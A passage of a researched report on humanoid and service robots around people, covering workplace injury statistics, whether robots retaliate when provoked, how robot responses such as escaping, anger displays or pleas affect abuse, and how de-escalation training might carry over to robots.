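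The reports disagree about much of the rest. The Israeli site Kikar and HuffPost Greece both identify the robot as Unitree's and say it kicked a phone, not a remote, but Kikar places the test in a Unitree factory and HuffPost Greece places it in a laboratory. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) credits the robot to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The robot may well be a Unitree, but the reports don't establish this. In RT's account, unnamed developers blame either faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor. Organiser's *Humanoid robot’s attack-like moves spark safety concerns in China* (2026) has a headline saying the robot "attacks its own engineer", but the line beneath says only that it appeared to kick him.

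The bow is the most useful clue, because a stored kung fu routine might end with one, while a robot that had lost its balance is unlikely to. The engineer most likely started such a routine while standing too close, which would make this another case of a person in the path of a programmed motion. A sensor fault could still have turned the robot towards him. Either way, the footage shows no provocation, unless starting the program is considered provocation.

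At two public shows, humanoid robots struck children. On 21 March, a Unitree robot swinging its arms at a show in Shaanxi spun around and hit a boy in the face, according to Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo*. On 1 June, a humanoid in Xinjiang kicked a boy in the abdomen, and he fell in pain. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, lists the robot as allegedly a G1. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers considered the robot to have worked "as intended". If they were right, the organisers' mistake was to let a child stand within kicking range. Neither child was a worker, but a shop that runs a dancing humanoid among its staff takes the same risk.

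A clip that Kikar misdates to February 2026 shows a Unitree robot lunging at spectators in Tianjin, but it was already circulating a year earlier. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) describes an attack on someone who offered a handshake, and attributes it to a programming or sensor error. New Atlas could not verify the clip. Multiple articles based on the same clip count as one piece of evidence, both for this incident and for others known mainly from video.

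### How many workers do robots injure?

The best count of deaths is still Layne's 41, about 1.6 a year. Layne works for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US agency that researches workplace safety. He searched a national register of deaths at work for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read the descriptions to check that a robot was really involved. NIOSH had earlier given a figure of 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, a shorter period. People still quote it, but the later study sets out its method, and its stricter checking may explain the lower number. Layne himself thinks 41 is an undercount, because some descriptions were too brief and his list of words too short. (Ivanova gives the period as 15 years; it is 26.)

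There is no equally careful count for later years. *Accident Search Results*, from the federal workplace safety regulator OSHA, lists 20 accidents under the keyword "robot" between January 2019 and February 2024. Nine were fatal, including one death from natural causes. Some accidents clearly involved robots, such as one in September 2022 in which a spot-welding robot crushed a worker, but others may not have, such as one in which a worker died while lubricating a machine's rollers.

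The newest official injury data come from *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026). Three reviewers read 2,399 possible cases and kept 1,076. Most were minor, with 85% leading to no more than a week off work. Many had little to do with a robot hitting someone. Overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting parts, accounted for 21% of claims, and in 19% the robot had no power.

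US employers must report more serious injuries, such as amputations, to OSHA. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) used these reports. Stationary robots mainly cut off fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* found that over 95% of robot accidents that injured operators in South Korea happened in manufacturing.

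| Source | Place and period | Method | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | United States, 1992–2017 | Keyword search of death records, then manual review | 41 deaths |
| OSHA | United States, January 2019 to February 2024 | Keyword search of accident records, no further check | 20 accidents, 9 of them fatal |
| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | United States, 2015–2022 | Employers' severe injury reports | 77 accidents, 93 injuries |
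| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | Keyword search of compensation claims, then three reviewers | 1,076 claims |
| *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* | South Korea, 2009–2019 | Reported accidents | 369 accidents |

These figures can't be added together or used to rank countries, because they count different things and some of the American ones overlap. It is also hard to judge the risk per worker from them. Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the two decades while robots became more common, and Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped. But they had no reliable employee numbers to calculate rates, and the last year was 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories. Ohio's data also leave out most very large employers, which insure themselves. This is a serious gap because 29 of the 41 deaths Layne identified happened at workplaces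 with more than 100 employees.

Humanoids are almost entirely missing from the data. The most careful studies end between 2017 and 2022, while City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* forecasts that Chinese shipments will rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026. Factory experience is still limited. The article describes about a dozen humanoids that had run for around 1,000 hours after a year at a Chinese bearing maker. Even if they had injured nobody, that record would be statistically consistent with a rate as high as three injuries per 1,000 hours, which no factory would accept.

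The datasets above also omit near misses, because death records and compensation claims cover only cases where someone was hurt. The September test in Shaoxing would not appear in any of them, even if it had happened in Ohio. Employers that use humanoids should log every unexpected movement near a person, along with the software version and what the robot was running at the time.

### Has a robot hurt anyone for provoking it?

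No documented injury was a response to provocation, as far as the records show. For conventional industrial robots, this is strong evidence against retaliation, mainly because of how they work. An arm that replays a list of joint positions has no input that represents an insult or a shove as a person's act, so it can't choose a movement in response to one.

The injury statistics are weaker evidence about provocation than they seem, because nobody designed them to detect it. Layne recorded whether the robot was moving under its own power and whether maintenance was under way, but not how the victim had treated the robot. The Ohio study's coding scheme has a category for violence, but it covers injuries by persons or animals, so a blow from a robot would normally be coded as contact with objects and equipment, whatever led to it. A worker who was kicking a robot when it hit him also has good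 reason to leave the kicking out of his claim.

The evidence that humanoids don't hit people in response to provocation is weak. In three fairly clear cases a humanoid hit a person's body: the engineer in the motion-capture suit and the boys in Shaanxi and Xinjiang. The reports mention no provocation in any of them. But even if these three were a random sample, they would be compatible with up to 63% of all such cases being responses to provocation. The Saratov video is the only prominent one in which a push came first, and the cause of the robot's behaviour in it is unknown. Probably few humanoids so far have had software that could recognise hostility and choose a response, so their record can't show how robots with AI planners will behave.

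Provoking a robot can also lead to an injury even if the robot doesn't retaliate. A shoved humanoid may fall on the person who shoved it, or hit someone's shin as it steps to regain its balance. Incident forms should therefore include a question about what people were doing to the robot just before the injury, and a promise that workers won't lose compensation for answering honestly.

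## Which robot responses reduce abuse?

Children abused a robot less when it moved away from them, and they blocked a robot less often when it displayed fury. Pleas and displays of pain restrain some people but entertain others. Studies of verbal replies rarely measured whether the abuse stopped, and none of the experiments tested employees who meet the same robot every day.

### Moving away

In a study of how people treat robots, a wheeled humanoid called Robovie 2 patrolled a shopping centre in Osaka. When someone blocked its path, it politely asked them to step aside, and if they didn't move, it went the other way. Groups of unsupervised children blocked it on purpose, and some went on to hit and kick it.

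IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* explains how Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015) then taught the robot to escape. They first built a statistical model of the abuse, which showed that it happened mainly when children were in groups and no adults were near. The escape system applies this model in three steps:

1. When the robot meets someone, the system registers how long the encounter has lasted, how crowded the area is, and whether the people nearby are taller or shorter than 1.4 metres.
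2. The model turns these measurements into a probability of abuse.
3. If the probability is too high, the robot changes course towards a busier area or a taller person.

The height threshold is a crude way to tell children from adults. If two small children have blocked the robot for a minute in an empty corridor, for example, it should head for the nearest adults, who may restrain them. The advantage is that the robot doesn't have to persuade the children to stop abusing it, which the researchers had already found hard to do.

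*Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024) reports that an escape system for robots reduced the number of abuse cases. Two of the three researchers helped build that system. Hiding also tends to reduce abuse, according to the paper, but a robot isn't doing its job while it is escaping or hiding.

The method would need changes to work among employees. Nearly all adults are taller than 1.4 metres, so the robot could no longer identify likely abusers by height and might even head straight for one. In a shop, the rule would also steer it away from customers who are short or use a wheelchair. A warehouse robot could instead estimate the risk from the place and time of day, using records of where people had blocked it before, without needing a file on each employee.

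A robot also needs somewhere to escape to. A hospital's automated guided vehicle can't get past a trolley that a porter has left in front of it. If the porter wants the robot gone, leaving gives him what he wants. Moving away makes more sense when people are playing with the robot, because it interrupts their game, although some may chase it.

### Anger

Nishiwaki and colleagues wanted to stop abuse at the point where a single child starts blocking a robot, before others join in. They asked ten members of their laboratory how they would react in the robot's place, had colleagues act out the reactions, and arrived at three kinds of anger:

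- In furious anger, the robot speaks louder, faster and at a higher pitch, turns left and right on the spot, and swings its right arm as if to shake the person off.
- In quiet anger, it looks down, speaks louder but at a lower pitch, and moves its arm as if swinging a clenched fist.
- In scolding anger, it points at the person and lectures, for instance about how unpleasant bullying is for the victim.

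The software keeps an anger score between 0 and 100 that rises by 2 points for every second someone blocks the path and falls by 0.5 points for every second the path is clear. The robot behaves normally below 65, displays mild anger from 65, and displays strong anger from 95. When the score starts at zero, a child has to block the path for 32.5 seconds to trigger mild anger and 47.5 seconds to trigger strong anger. Once the score has reached 100, the path must stay clear for more than 70 seconds before the robot behaves normally again, so a child who comes back within a minute gets an angry reaction straight away.

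Twenty-three children aged seven to nine each met the robot four times, for six minutes each, during breaks from arithmetic problems. The robot displayed a different kind of anger in each of three sessions, and in the other it only asked the child repeatedly to move. It wore a new hat and name tag each time to suggest a different robot. An adult working with the researchers showed the child how to block the robot, invited the child to try, and then moved to a corner. The researchers then counted how often the child stepped into the robot's path.

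The children abused the robot 4.65 times on average when it only asked politely and 2.91 times when it displayed furious anger, a drop of 37%. Quiet anger and scolding anger made no significant difference compared with asking politely. The results for furious anger also didn't differ significantly from those for the other two kinds, so they don't prove that it works better.

None of the robot's displays of anger significantly reduced the total time that children spent blocking it. Some children ignored the display and stood in the way for very long stretches. This makes the result less useful in practice, because someone waiting for a delivery cares more about the minutes lost than the number of interruptions.

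The furious robot may have worked by frightening the children. In interviews, nine called it scary, compared with seven for the scolding robot, five for the quiet one and none for the polite one. But 13 children said the robot's behaviour made them curious or amused them. One found it scary but still wanted to hear what it would say next. An angry robot may therefore attract some of the children it is supposed to deter.

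The experiment may also not have reproduced abuse. The children blocked the robot because an adult had suggested it, in a small laboratory room where the patrol served no purpose. Nishiwaki and colleagues answer that children in shopping centres also copy others, and that most participants paid little attention to the adult afterwards. Still, a child who blocks a robot at an adult's suggestion may give up more easily than one who came up with the idea.

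Even if the effect is real, frightening people to clear a corridor has serious drawbacks. Nishiwaki and colleagues ask who would be responsible if a robot scared a child too much, and suggest trying other methods first. In a hospital, patients would hear the shouting too. The swinging arm is also risky because it moves close to someone who has just refused to step back.

### Pleas, alarms and displays of pain

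Asking people to stop is simpler than frightening them, but it often fails. In *Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024), a small humanoid robot called Nao offered cookies to passers-by on a New Zealand university campus. Twenty-one people stole cookies. Nine touched the robot uninvited, and eight of them kept pressing its power button. The robot replied "Do not touch me" or "Do not take a cookie without my permission". Two people quickly walked away, but most of the others were amused and touched the robot more, until the experimenters told them to stop. Nobody stole from or touched the human who made the same offers.

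The people involved were mostly young adults, so the observation is more relevant to workplaces than studies of children are. But it was a by-product of research on suspiciously generous offers, and because the robot always protested, there is no way to tell whether silence would have worked better.

A recurring problem is that people find a robot's reactions to abuse amusing. Strait and colleagues describe staff members who hit and strangled a Pleo, a toy dinosaur, and smashed it against a table to see how it would react. Its reactions were designed to arouse empathy, but the staff laughed throughout. In the Osaka shopping centre, half of the abusive children interviewed believed their behaviour was stressful or painful for the robot. A more convincing display of suffering would hardly have stopped those children, since they already believed it was suffering.

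Experiments by Marieke Wieringa at Radboud University in the Netherlands seem to suggest the opposite. Participants who could choose between shaking a robot and doing a boring task were more likely to choose the task if the robot made pitiful noises, according to International Business Times' *People Will Feel Sorry For Robots That Make Pitiful Noises, Researcher Finds*. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* suggests that the hitchhiking robot hitchBOT might have fared better if it had begged for mercy.

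It is a big leap from Wieringa's experiment to deliberate abuse. The participants probably had no wish to hurt the robot. The experiment gave them the option, and the robot's noises helped dissuade them. Whoever tore off hitchBOT's head had chosen to do it. Displays of pain probably restrain people who are already reluctant but do little to stop people who are enjoying themselves.

Alarms work differently, because they draw attention to the abuser instead of appealing to pity. Starship's delivery robots screech when someone picks them up, which deters theft and vandalism, according to the encyclopaedia article *Violence against robots*. An operations manager at Coco, a rival company, told Semafor that its robots' alarm "tends to deter tampering". Both claims are plausible for a busy street, where a thief doesn't want to be noticed, but an alarm would be less suitable for a hospital ward at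 night, where it would mostly disturb patients. Companies could test the deterrent effect by switching off the alarm on half of their robots and comparing the losses.

Displays of pain also face the objection that they are deceptive, because the robot isn't in pain. One reply is that they can't deceive people, because people know this. But people can know that a robot has no feelings and still feel guilty about hurting it. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* reports that people felt guiltier about mistreating a robot if it displayed distress. The display can therefore change what people do without changing what they believe, which makes it manipulative even if it deceives nobody.

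Wieringa warns that companies could exploit this compassion once they find a way to profit from it. A robot that makes customers feel guilty about kicking it could also make them feel guilty about cancelling a subscription. An employer could use the same guilt to make staff hurry whenever a robot is waiting for them.

Abuse damages equipment and upsets onlookers, and it might make people more used to mistreating each other. Defenders of feigned distress can argue that it helps prevent these harms, but a robot can often try to prevent them with true statements instead. For example, it can say "You are bending my arm, and I have called the supervisor" if it has called the supervisor. A whimper would suggest pain that isn't there, and workers who learn to ignore a robot's false cries may also ignore a real alarm from the same loudspeaker.

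Nishiwaki and colleagues compare an angry robot with a dog that someone keeps prodding. People accept the dog's anger, and developers already give robots other artificial emotions, so robots could arguably show anger too. One objection is that a dog's growl warns of a real bite. If the robot won't do anything, its anger is a bluff, and people who see it every day will find that out.

### Getting witnesses to step in

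Witnesses may want to stop the abuse for their own sake. In *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions*, Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues showed 417 people an 11-second video of a man attacking either another person or a Nao robot. The attack on the robot distressed viewers, but less than the attack on the person. Viewers who had recently experienced psychological aggression reported more distress, and men found the abuse of the robot funnier than other participants did. An employer therefore has a reason to stop robot abuse even if the robot is cheap to repair.

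*Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a robot's reaction to abuse can prompt bystanders to intervene. Each of 48 participants learned Braille letters alongside an actor, who made mistakes on purpose and responded by abusing Cozmo, a small toy robot. He insulted it, then picked it up, pushed its head down, shook it and knocked it over. In some sessions the robot ignored the abuse, in others it displayed sadness and later anger, and in others it played a sad animation and shut down for 15 seconds.

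Forty-five of the 48 participants set the robot upright again, 38 of them while the actor was still there, and 27 made remarks that discouraged the abuse. Nobody told the actor outright to stop. Some asked why he was angry, and some moved the robot out of his reach.

The robot's reaction did not significantly change how many people helped. When the robot shut down, people rated the verbal abuse as worse, at an average of 6.6 out of 7 compared with about 5.1 for each of the other reactions. The shutdown also distressed people more than the emotional display did. Tan and colleagues conclude that shutting down seemed to be the most effective way to motivate people to help, but they based this on how people felt rather than what they did. Only 16 people saw each reaction, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

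The emotional display may even have backfired. People called the robot annoying in five answers, all from sessions in which it kept making angry noises. Tan and colleagues suggest that the angry noises may also have made the robot look able to defend itself.

A sad reaction from other robots may work better. In an experiment by Connolly and colleagues (2020), participants who saw someone mistreat a yellow Cozmo were more likely to intervene if the robots standing by looked sad, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans From Abusing Other Robots?* Unlike the shutdown, this changed what people did. But Nishiwaki and colleagues point out that both experiments used small robots in a laboratory with only two people present. A group of sad-looking robots also raises the same objection about manipulation as a single whimpering robot.

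People may be less likely to help a robot outside the laboratory. *Can Robots Be Bullied?* (Sanoubari, Young and colleagues, 2021), an online survey, found that people were less willing to intervene for a bullied robot than for a bullied person. Tan's participants also had little to fear, because the actor threatened only the toy.

A robot's appearance could also influence witnesses. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, 201 people each watched one of three online videos of robot abuse. Those who saw a two-legged robot or a Unitree G1 humanoid reported more anger (average scores of 4.2 and 4.1) than those who saw a spider-like robot (3.0). Software that analysed viewers' faces through webcams detected more anger only for the two-legged robot, which viewers also found the eeriest.

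The comparison has a serious flaw, because the abuse differed along with the robots. Someone broke off the spider's legs one by one, kicked the two-legged robot until it fell over, and struck and taunted the humanoid. Either the kind of violence or the robots' looks could explain the differences. The viewers also had no chance to intervene, and being angry at a video is very different from confronting a colleague. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026) appears to describe the same 201 participants and videos, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

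### Answering insults and attacks

Some delivery companies have their robots ignore minor attacks. Starship's co-founder said that some people kick the robots in passing and "our robot just drives on", according to Supermarket News' *People Are Kicking Food Delivery Robots* (2018). The head of Serve, another delivery company, told Semafor that its robots are built to cope with being kicked over and that problems arise in fewer than 1% of 100,000 trips. These accounts suggest that a sturdy robot can often ignore minor attacks without serious trouble, but they don't show that ignoring people reduces abuse.

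Ignoring insults gives the abuser nothing to laugh at, but silence can look like approval. Garcia Goo and colleagues argue that a robot should respond in a way that shows it doesn't condone abuse, although they didn't test any responses.

A rebuke makes disapproval clear, but there is little evidence that it stops abuse. In *Reaction to vandalism*, Layer and Pollmann recommend that a robot under attack respond with a direct, strong spoken message combined with sound. They rate this design as initially validated in user studies. However, Nao's protests amused most people, and the scolding robot's rebukes had no significant effect.

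A robot that answers rudely could make the situation worse for everyone nearby. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues, 2024), 24 students each sat next to a researcher who played a customer, while a humanoid robot called Pepper served them as a waiter. The customer and the robot followed scripts in which each could be polite or rude. The students rated each scene from 1 to 5.

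| Customer | Robot | Robot's behaviour was justifiable | Robot's behaviour was socially acceptable | Student felt comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | Polite | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Rude | Polite | 4.1 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Rude | Rude | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Polite | Rude | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

The students found the robot's rudeness much more justifiable when the customer had been rude first, but they still preferred a polite answer. They were least comfortable when both sides were rude. That is a good reason for a shop or reception desk to keep its robot polite, because other customers have to listen to the exchange.

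When the students gave their general opinions afterwards, they rated robots that are rude to rude people more harshly than people who are rude to rude robots. Their main reason was that robots have no feelings and therefore no right to act offended. But in the scene where both were rude, they found the robot's behaviour more justifiable than the customer's (3.2 compared with 1.8), probably because the customer had started it. In their written answers, 20 of the 24 disapproved of people being rude to rude robots, while only 17 had objections to robots being rude to rude people. The students seem to have disliked the idea of rude robots more than the particular robot that answered back. The experiment doesn't show whether a rude reply would make a real customer behave better, because its customer was following a script.

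A robot can also end the conversation. For *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment*, Blair, Gregory and Foster (2025) spent three days watching visitors talk to a robot in a large British church. The robot answered questions about the building and ended the interaction if people kept talking about something else. When it did this with one group, a visitor called it "a whore". Its feminine voice may have influenced the choice of insult.

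One insult isn't enough evidence that ending a conversation provokes people, especially since this group had already been testing the robot's limits. But the visitors may have felt insulted because the robot cut them off for changing the subject, which isn't abuse. A robot could instead give one warning after an insult, end the conversation only if the insults continue, and explain how to start again. Even if the person's last words are an insult, the robot won't give a reply that might encourage another.

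### What might work on colleagues

Employees get used to a robot, which changes most of these results. Some of the abuse by children and passers-by comes from curiosity, which should fade after a few weeks. The effect of a surprising response should fade too. An angry robot may startle a porter at first, but within days he will know that nothing happens after the shouting. The children in the anger experiment spent only 24 minutes in total with the robot, too little to show whether they would have got used to it.

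The findings about witnesses may carry over best to workplaces. Many of Tan's participants helped because they wanted the robot to work or didn't want it to break. Colleagues who depend on a delivery have the same motive, probably a stronger one. A robot can appeal to this motive, rather than to pity, by truthfully announcing that it is blocked and is carrying lunches for ward 6. This would probably work better where staff find the robot useful than on a ward where it mostly gets in the way.

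Bystanders may be more or less willing to intervene when they know the abuser. Some of Tan's participants kept quiet because they didn't want to tell a stranger what to do, a reason that doesn't apply among colleagues. But the person kicking the robot may be a friend or a manager, and a nurse who speaks up has to work with him the next day. A robot shouldn't urge anyone to confront an aggressive colleague. It can message a supervisor instead, which also avoids singling out one employee in front of the others.

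Moving away could work on adults who tease a robot for fun, provided the robot has room to leave and something else to do in the meantime. Neither moving away nor shutting down is likely to work on people who want the robot gone, because they see a blocked robot as a success. Only dealing with their complaint is likely to help.

A calm, polite reply is a sensible default because it is less unpleasant for people within earshot than a rude one, although nobody has shown that it reduces abuse. Displays of pain are harder to defend because they seem to have little effect on determined abusers, they manipulate considerate colleagues, and they would probably become less effective with repetition.

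Employers with several robots could test some of these responses themselves. Each week, they could randomly choose whether blocked robots wait silently, make one factual announcement, or leave and come back later. They would then compare how many minutes per hour of operation people blocked the robots under each response. The trial should last for months to show whether any reduction lasts.

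## How can a robot calm a confrontation?

Hospitals teach staff to calm angry people by keeping their distance, saying little, listening and getting help, and a robot can copy much of this. Researchers have tested several of these behaviours on calm people but hardly any on people who are already angry. A robot must also detect a confrontation, and because real attacks are rare, most of its alarms would be false.

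### What de-escalation training teaches

Hospital training often draws on Richmond, Berlin and colleagues' *Verbal De-escalation of the Agitated Patient*, a consensus statement from American emergency psychiatry. It tells staff to stay at least two arm's lengths from the patient, stand at an angle, keep their hands open and visible, and avoid staring. Neither person should block the other's way out. Only one staff member should talk, in short sentences, because an agitated patient may struggle to follow more.

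The clinician listens, finds something in the complaint to agree with, says what the patient should do, and then repeats the loop as needed. If a patient is angry after three failed attempts to draw blood, the next nurse might start by agreeing that three is a lot. The loop may need a dozen rounds, which Richmond and colleagues estimate would take ten minutes at most, but inexperienced clinicians tend to give up after one short attempt. Staff also set limits without making threats, offer choices such as a drink or a phone call, and promise only what they can deliver. If they have had to use force, they talk it through afterwards with the patient and with each other.

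Guards and shop staff learn similar skills. *Handling Aggressive Customers*, by the British training company Get Licensed, presents a three-step method that is part of security licence training. But there is little research on shops. Koeppen and Hopkins (2025), in *Surviving on the frontline*, point out that researchers seldom discuss how guards react to the constant possibility of violence. *Does de‐escalation training work?* identified 64 evaluations over 40 years across all professions, most of them from nursing and psychiatry. Definitions of "de-escalation" also differ, as the Niskanen Center (2026) shows for policing, so two courses with that name may teach different things.

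### Does the training reduce violence?

*Effectiveness of De-Escalation in Reducing Aggression and Coercion in Acute Psychiatric Units* (Celofiga, Kores Plesnicar and colleagues, 2022) reports the strongest result. The trial randomly assigned Slovenia's six psychiatric hospitals either to train their acute-ward staff in de-escalation or to carry on as usual. The 16-hour course drew partly on the American guidance. The two groups of wards had similar rates of aggression before the course, but afterwards the trained wards had 73% fewer aggressive incidents than the others and 86% fewer severe ones.

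Six hospitals are very few to randomise, though, and the staff who recorded the incidents knew whether they had taken the course. Trained staff may have stopped counting outbursts they had learned to handle. Physical restraint is harder to overlook, because every hospital documents it on standard forms. Restraint because of aggression fell to 30% of the rate on untrained wards, while restraint for other reasons didn't fall. This makes a real effect more likely, although staff who have just learned alternatives to restraint may use it less even if patients are just as aggressive.

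Cochrane's *Do education and training programs reduce aggressive behavior toward healthcare workers?* reports less encouraging results. Its nine studies, all published before the Slovenian trial, included 1,688 workers. In the only study that followed staff for more than a year, aggression was 14% more common after training, but the plausible range ran from 5% less to 37% more. Trained staff may also report more incidents, which would hide a real improvement.

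Other reviews leave the question open. In *Preventing Violence against Healthcare Workers in Hospital Settings*, ten of twelve studies reported less violence after an intervention, with reductions between 23% and 91.6%. But *Institutional Silence and Informal Coping* cites a review of training in forensic psychiatry, which treats mentally ill offenders. That review found no relevant effect on violent incidents, although staff felt safer. *Verbal de-escalation techniques for the prevention and management of workplace violence* (Seiyad, Nimako and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies and concluded that most can't establish cause and effect. The studies often reported that staff became more confident, which may be valuable for people but doesn't help a robot.

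The benefits also seem to fade. *Reducing physical assaults on residents through implementation of project BETA* describes a large American emergency department that introduced the guidance of Richmond and colleagues. A year later, the share of its trainee doctors assaulted by patients annually had fallen to 11.3%. After in-person teaching stopped, the rate rose to slightly above its original level. In one study covered by *Interventions for Workplace Violence Prevention in Emergency Departments*, violent events fell when more staff had trained in the previous 90 to 150 days, but older training made no difference. A robot would have an advantage here, if the techniques work at all, because its software wouldn't lose its training over time.

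A bigger problem for robot designers is that these courses teach all their techniques together, so even if the Slovenian result is right, designers can't tell whether the distance, the listening or the choices calmed people. If people calmed down mainly because another human sympathized with them, a robot that copies the distance and the tone of voice will have copied the least useful parts.

### Turning the advice into robot behaviour

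Keeping a distance is the easiest part to copy, but a robot may need to stay further away than a nurse does. *SensHRPS* (2025) summarises reviews showing that people often want more space from taller or more humanlike robots, and that their preferences depend heavily on the situation. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) discusses research which found that people feel less comfortable and want more space when a robot moves faster. It also warns that the comfortable distances between two people don't carry over directly to robots. A robot that can't keep its distance, for instance in a narrow corridor, should at least slow down.

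A robot's posture may also change how much room people want. *CALM* (2026) measures how far away people stop a humanoid that approaches them head-on with its arms in different positions. Stopping distance can reveal discomfort that questionnaires miss, since someone may report feeling comfortable and still stop the robot early. In *Safe Spot* (2024), people met a four-legged robot head-on or at a crossing and rated it safer when it looked submissive than when it looked dominant. Eleven of the 21 participants had a worse impression of the dominant version, and some explained their views by comparing the robot with an animal. A lowered body may therefore help a robot dog more than a humanoid, because a crouching humanoid might look as if it is about to spring.

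| Element | What people learn | Possible robot behaviour | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Stay two arm's lengths away | Back off until even an outstretched arm is that far away | With calm people |
| Approach angle | Stand at an angle and don't stare | Stop with body and head turned slightly aside | No known test on angry people |
| Speed | Move calmly | Slow down early, with no sudden arm movements | With calm people |
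| Height | Adopt an unthreatening posture | Lower the body slowly, from a distance | With calm people and a four-legged robot |
| Voice | One speaker, calm tone, short sentences | One short, quiet sentence, then silence when a colleague speaks | Wording only, in an online dispute over a lift |
| Choice | Offer alternatives that are really available | "I can wait here or come back in ten minutes" | No known test |
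| Exit | Leave both people a way out | Keep out of the line between the person and the door | No known test |
| Handover | Get help and let one person lead | Page a colleague, say so, and withdraw when they arrive | No known test |

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes an autonomous robot that spent a month in a school's de-escalation room, where students go to recover from anger or panic. The robot could switch between a few structured activities. A central difficulty was that the same remark can help at one stage of an outburst and do harm at another. Suggesting a game, for example, might distract a student who is settling down but infuriate one who is still shouting, so a robot that can't tell these stages apart should say very little.

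Empathy is the hardest part of de-escalation for a robot to adopt. Richmond and colleagues warn that patients may become angrier if they sense that a clinician is faking it, and a robot can't honestly say "I know how you feel". It can agree with facts instead, such as "You have been waiting for twenty minutes, and I am in your way." The Slovenian course also advised against stock phrases like "calm down" and false promises, so a robot shouldn't announce that help is coming until somebody has answered its call.

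### Disputes over who goes first

At work, a robot's most common confrontation will probably be a dispute over space. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) showed 335 online participants videos of a lift that had room for either them or a humanoid delivery robot. Participants imagined they were in a hurry and carrying heavy shopping. Some read that the robot would give people priority, and others read that it was programmed to be dominant. The robot then said either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!", and explained that its food delivery was urgent. If the robot took the lift, the participant had to wait 30 seconds.

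In the round where the robot made no request, between 34% and 48% of people let it go first, depending on the group. After a request, between 50% and 83% did, and the highest share was among people who expected a dominant robot and heard the polite request. Some of the increase could come from repetition, because the round without a request always came first.

Babel and colleagues found no significant difference in compliance between the polite request and the command. But they compared three pairs of fairly small groups, and compliance was higher with the polite request in all three (83% against 65%, 68% against 50%, and 62% against 56%). Pooling the groups gives about 70% for the polite request and 57% for the command, a gap that chance would rarely produce. So politeness probably makes people more likely to comply with a robot. Participants also trusted the polite robot more and found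 it more acceptable.

What the robot does after a refusal matters more for keeping people calm than how it asks. In some groups, the robot took the lift first whatever the participant had chosen. Among people who had expected it to wait, those who refused and were overruled reported much more reactance, the irritation people feel when something restricts their freedom, than those who had agreed. The average scores were 5.6 against 2.4 after the polite request and 5.5 against 3.1 after the command, so saying "please" made almost no difference to the people the robot overruled. A robot can ask once, but it should give way if the person refuses.

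Babel and colleagues suggest that people may need to stop seeing service robots as inferiors if the robots are to work efficiently. That seems too drastic a way to settle who uses a lift first. If a hospital robot sometimes carries urgent medicine, managers can tell staff that it has priority on those trips and put a notice by the lift doors. A short notice may be enough, since the text that made participants expect a dominant robot was only two sentences long. The rule needs exceptions for people who can't stand for long, a concern that Babel and colleagues also raise.

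These were also single encounters on video, which can't reproduce the presence of a heavy machine standing in a doorway. Employees would hear the same request every day. *It Will Not Take Long!* (Babel, Hock and colleagues, 2022) studied such requests over repeated encounters, and participants said they would be more willing to comply if a human gave the same command.

### When the conflict is between people

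Robots might also help when colleagues are in conflict. In *Using Robots to Moderate Team Conflict*, Jung, Martelaro and Hinds (2015) gave 57 teams (114 participants) a problem to solve with a robot present. An actor in each team made a hostile remark, either about the task or as a personal attack. The robot then either tried to repair the damage or did nothing. Contrary to what the researchers expected, when the robot tried to repair the damage after a personal attack, it made the team more aware of the conflict.

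A robot's public correction could be useful in a meeting where everyone would rather ignore a nasty remark. It is riskier when two people are about to fight, because it can humiliate the person corrected, and Richmond and colleagues warn staff never to humiliate an agitated patient. The robot could instead interrupt with something neutral or quietly message a supervisor.

Practising mediation with a robot is safer than letting the robot mediate, but the robot may add little. In *Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution* (Shrestha, Dukkipati and colleagues, 2026), 12 schoolchildren rehearsed settling a dispute between peers. Most liked the activity, but those who practised with a robot did not differ significantly from those who used a tablet in quiz results or in how they saw themselves. Such a small study could have detected only a very large difference,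 but a tablet is much cheaper than a robot.

If one person attacks another, a robot can respond without using force. Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023), in *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*, suggest that it could alert the police or security, sound a siren, record the attack, or try to calm or distract the attacker. A siren may bring help, but loud noise can agitate people further, so the robot should message security silently first and use the siren only when someone is getting hurt. It shouldn't delay the message to see whether talking works. Seiyad and colleagues note that relying on words alone may be unsafe when someone has a weapon, and that severely agitated, intoxicated or delirious people may be unable to process what is said to them.

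### How a robot might recognise aggression

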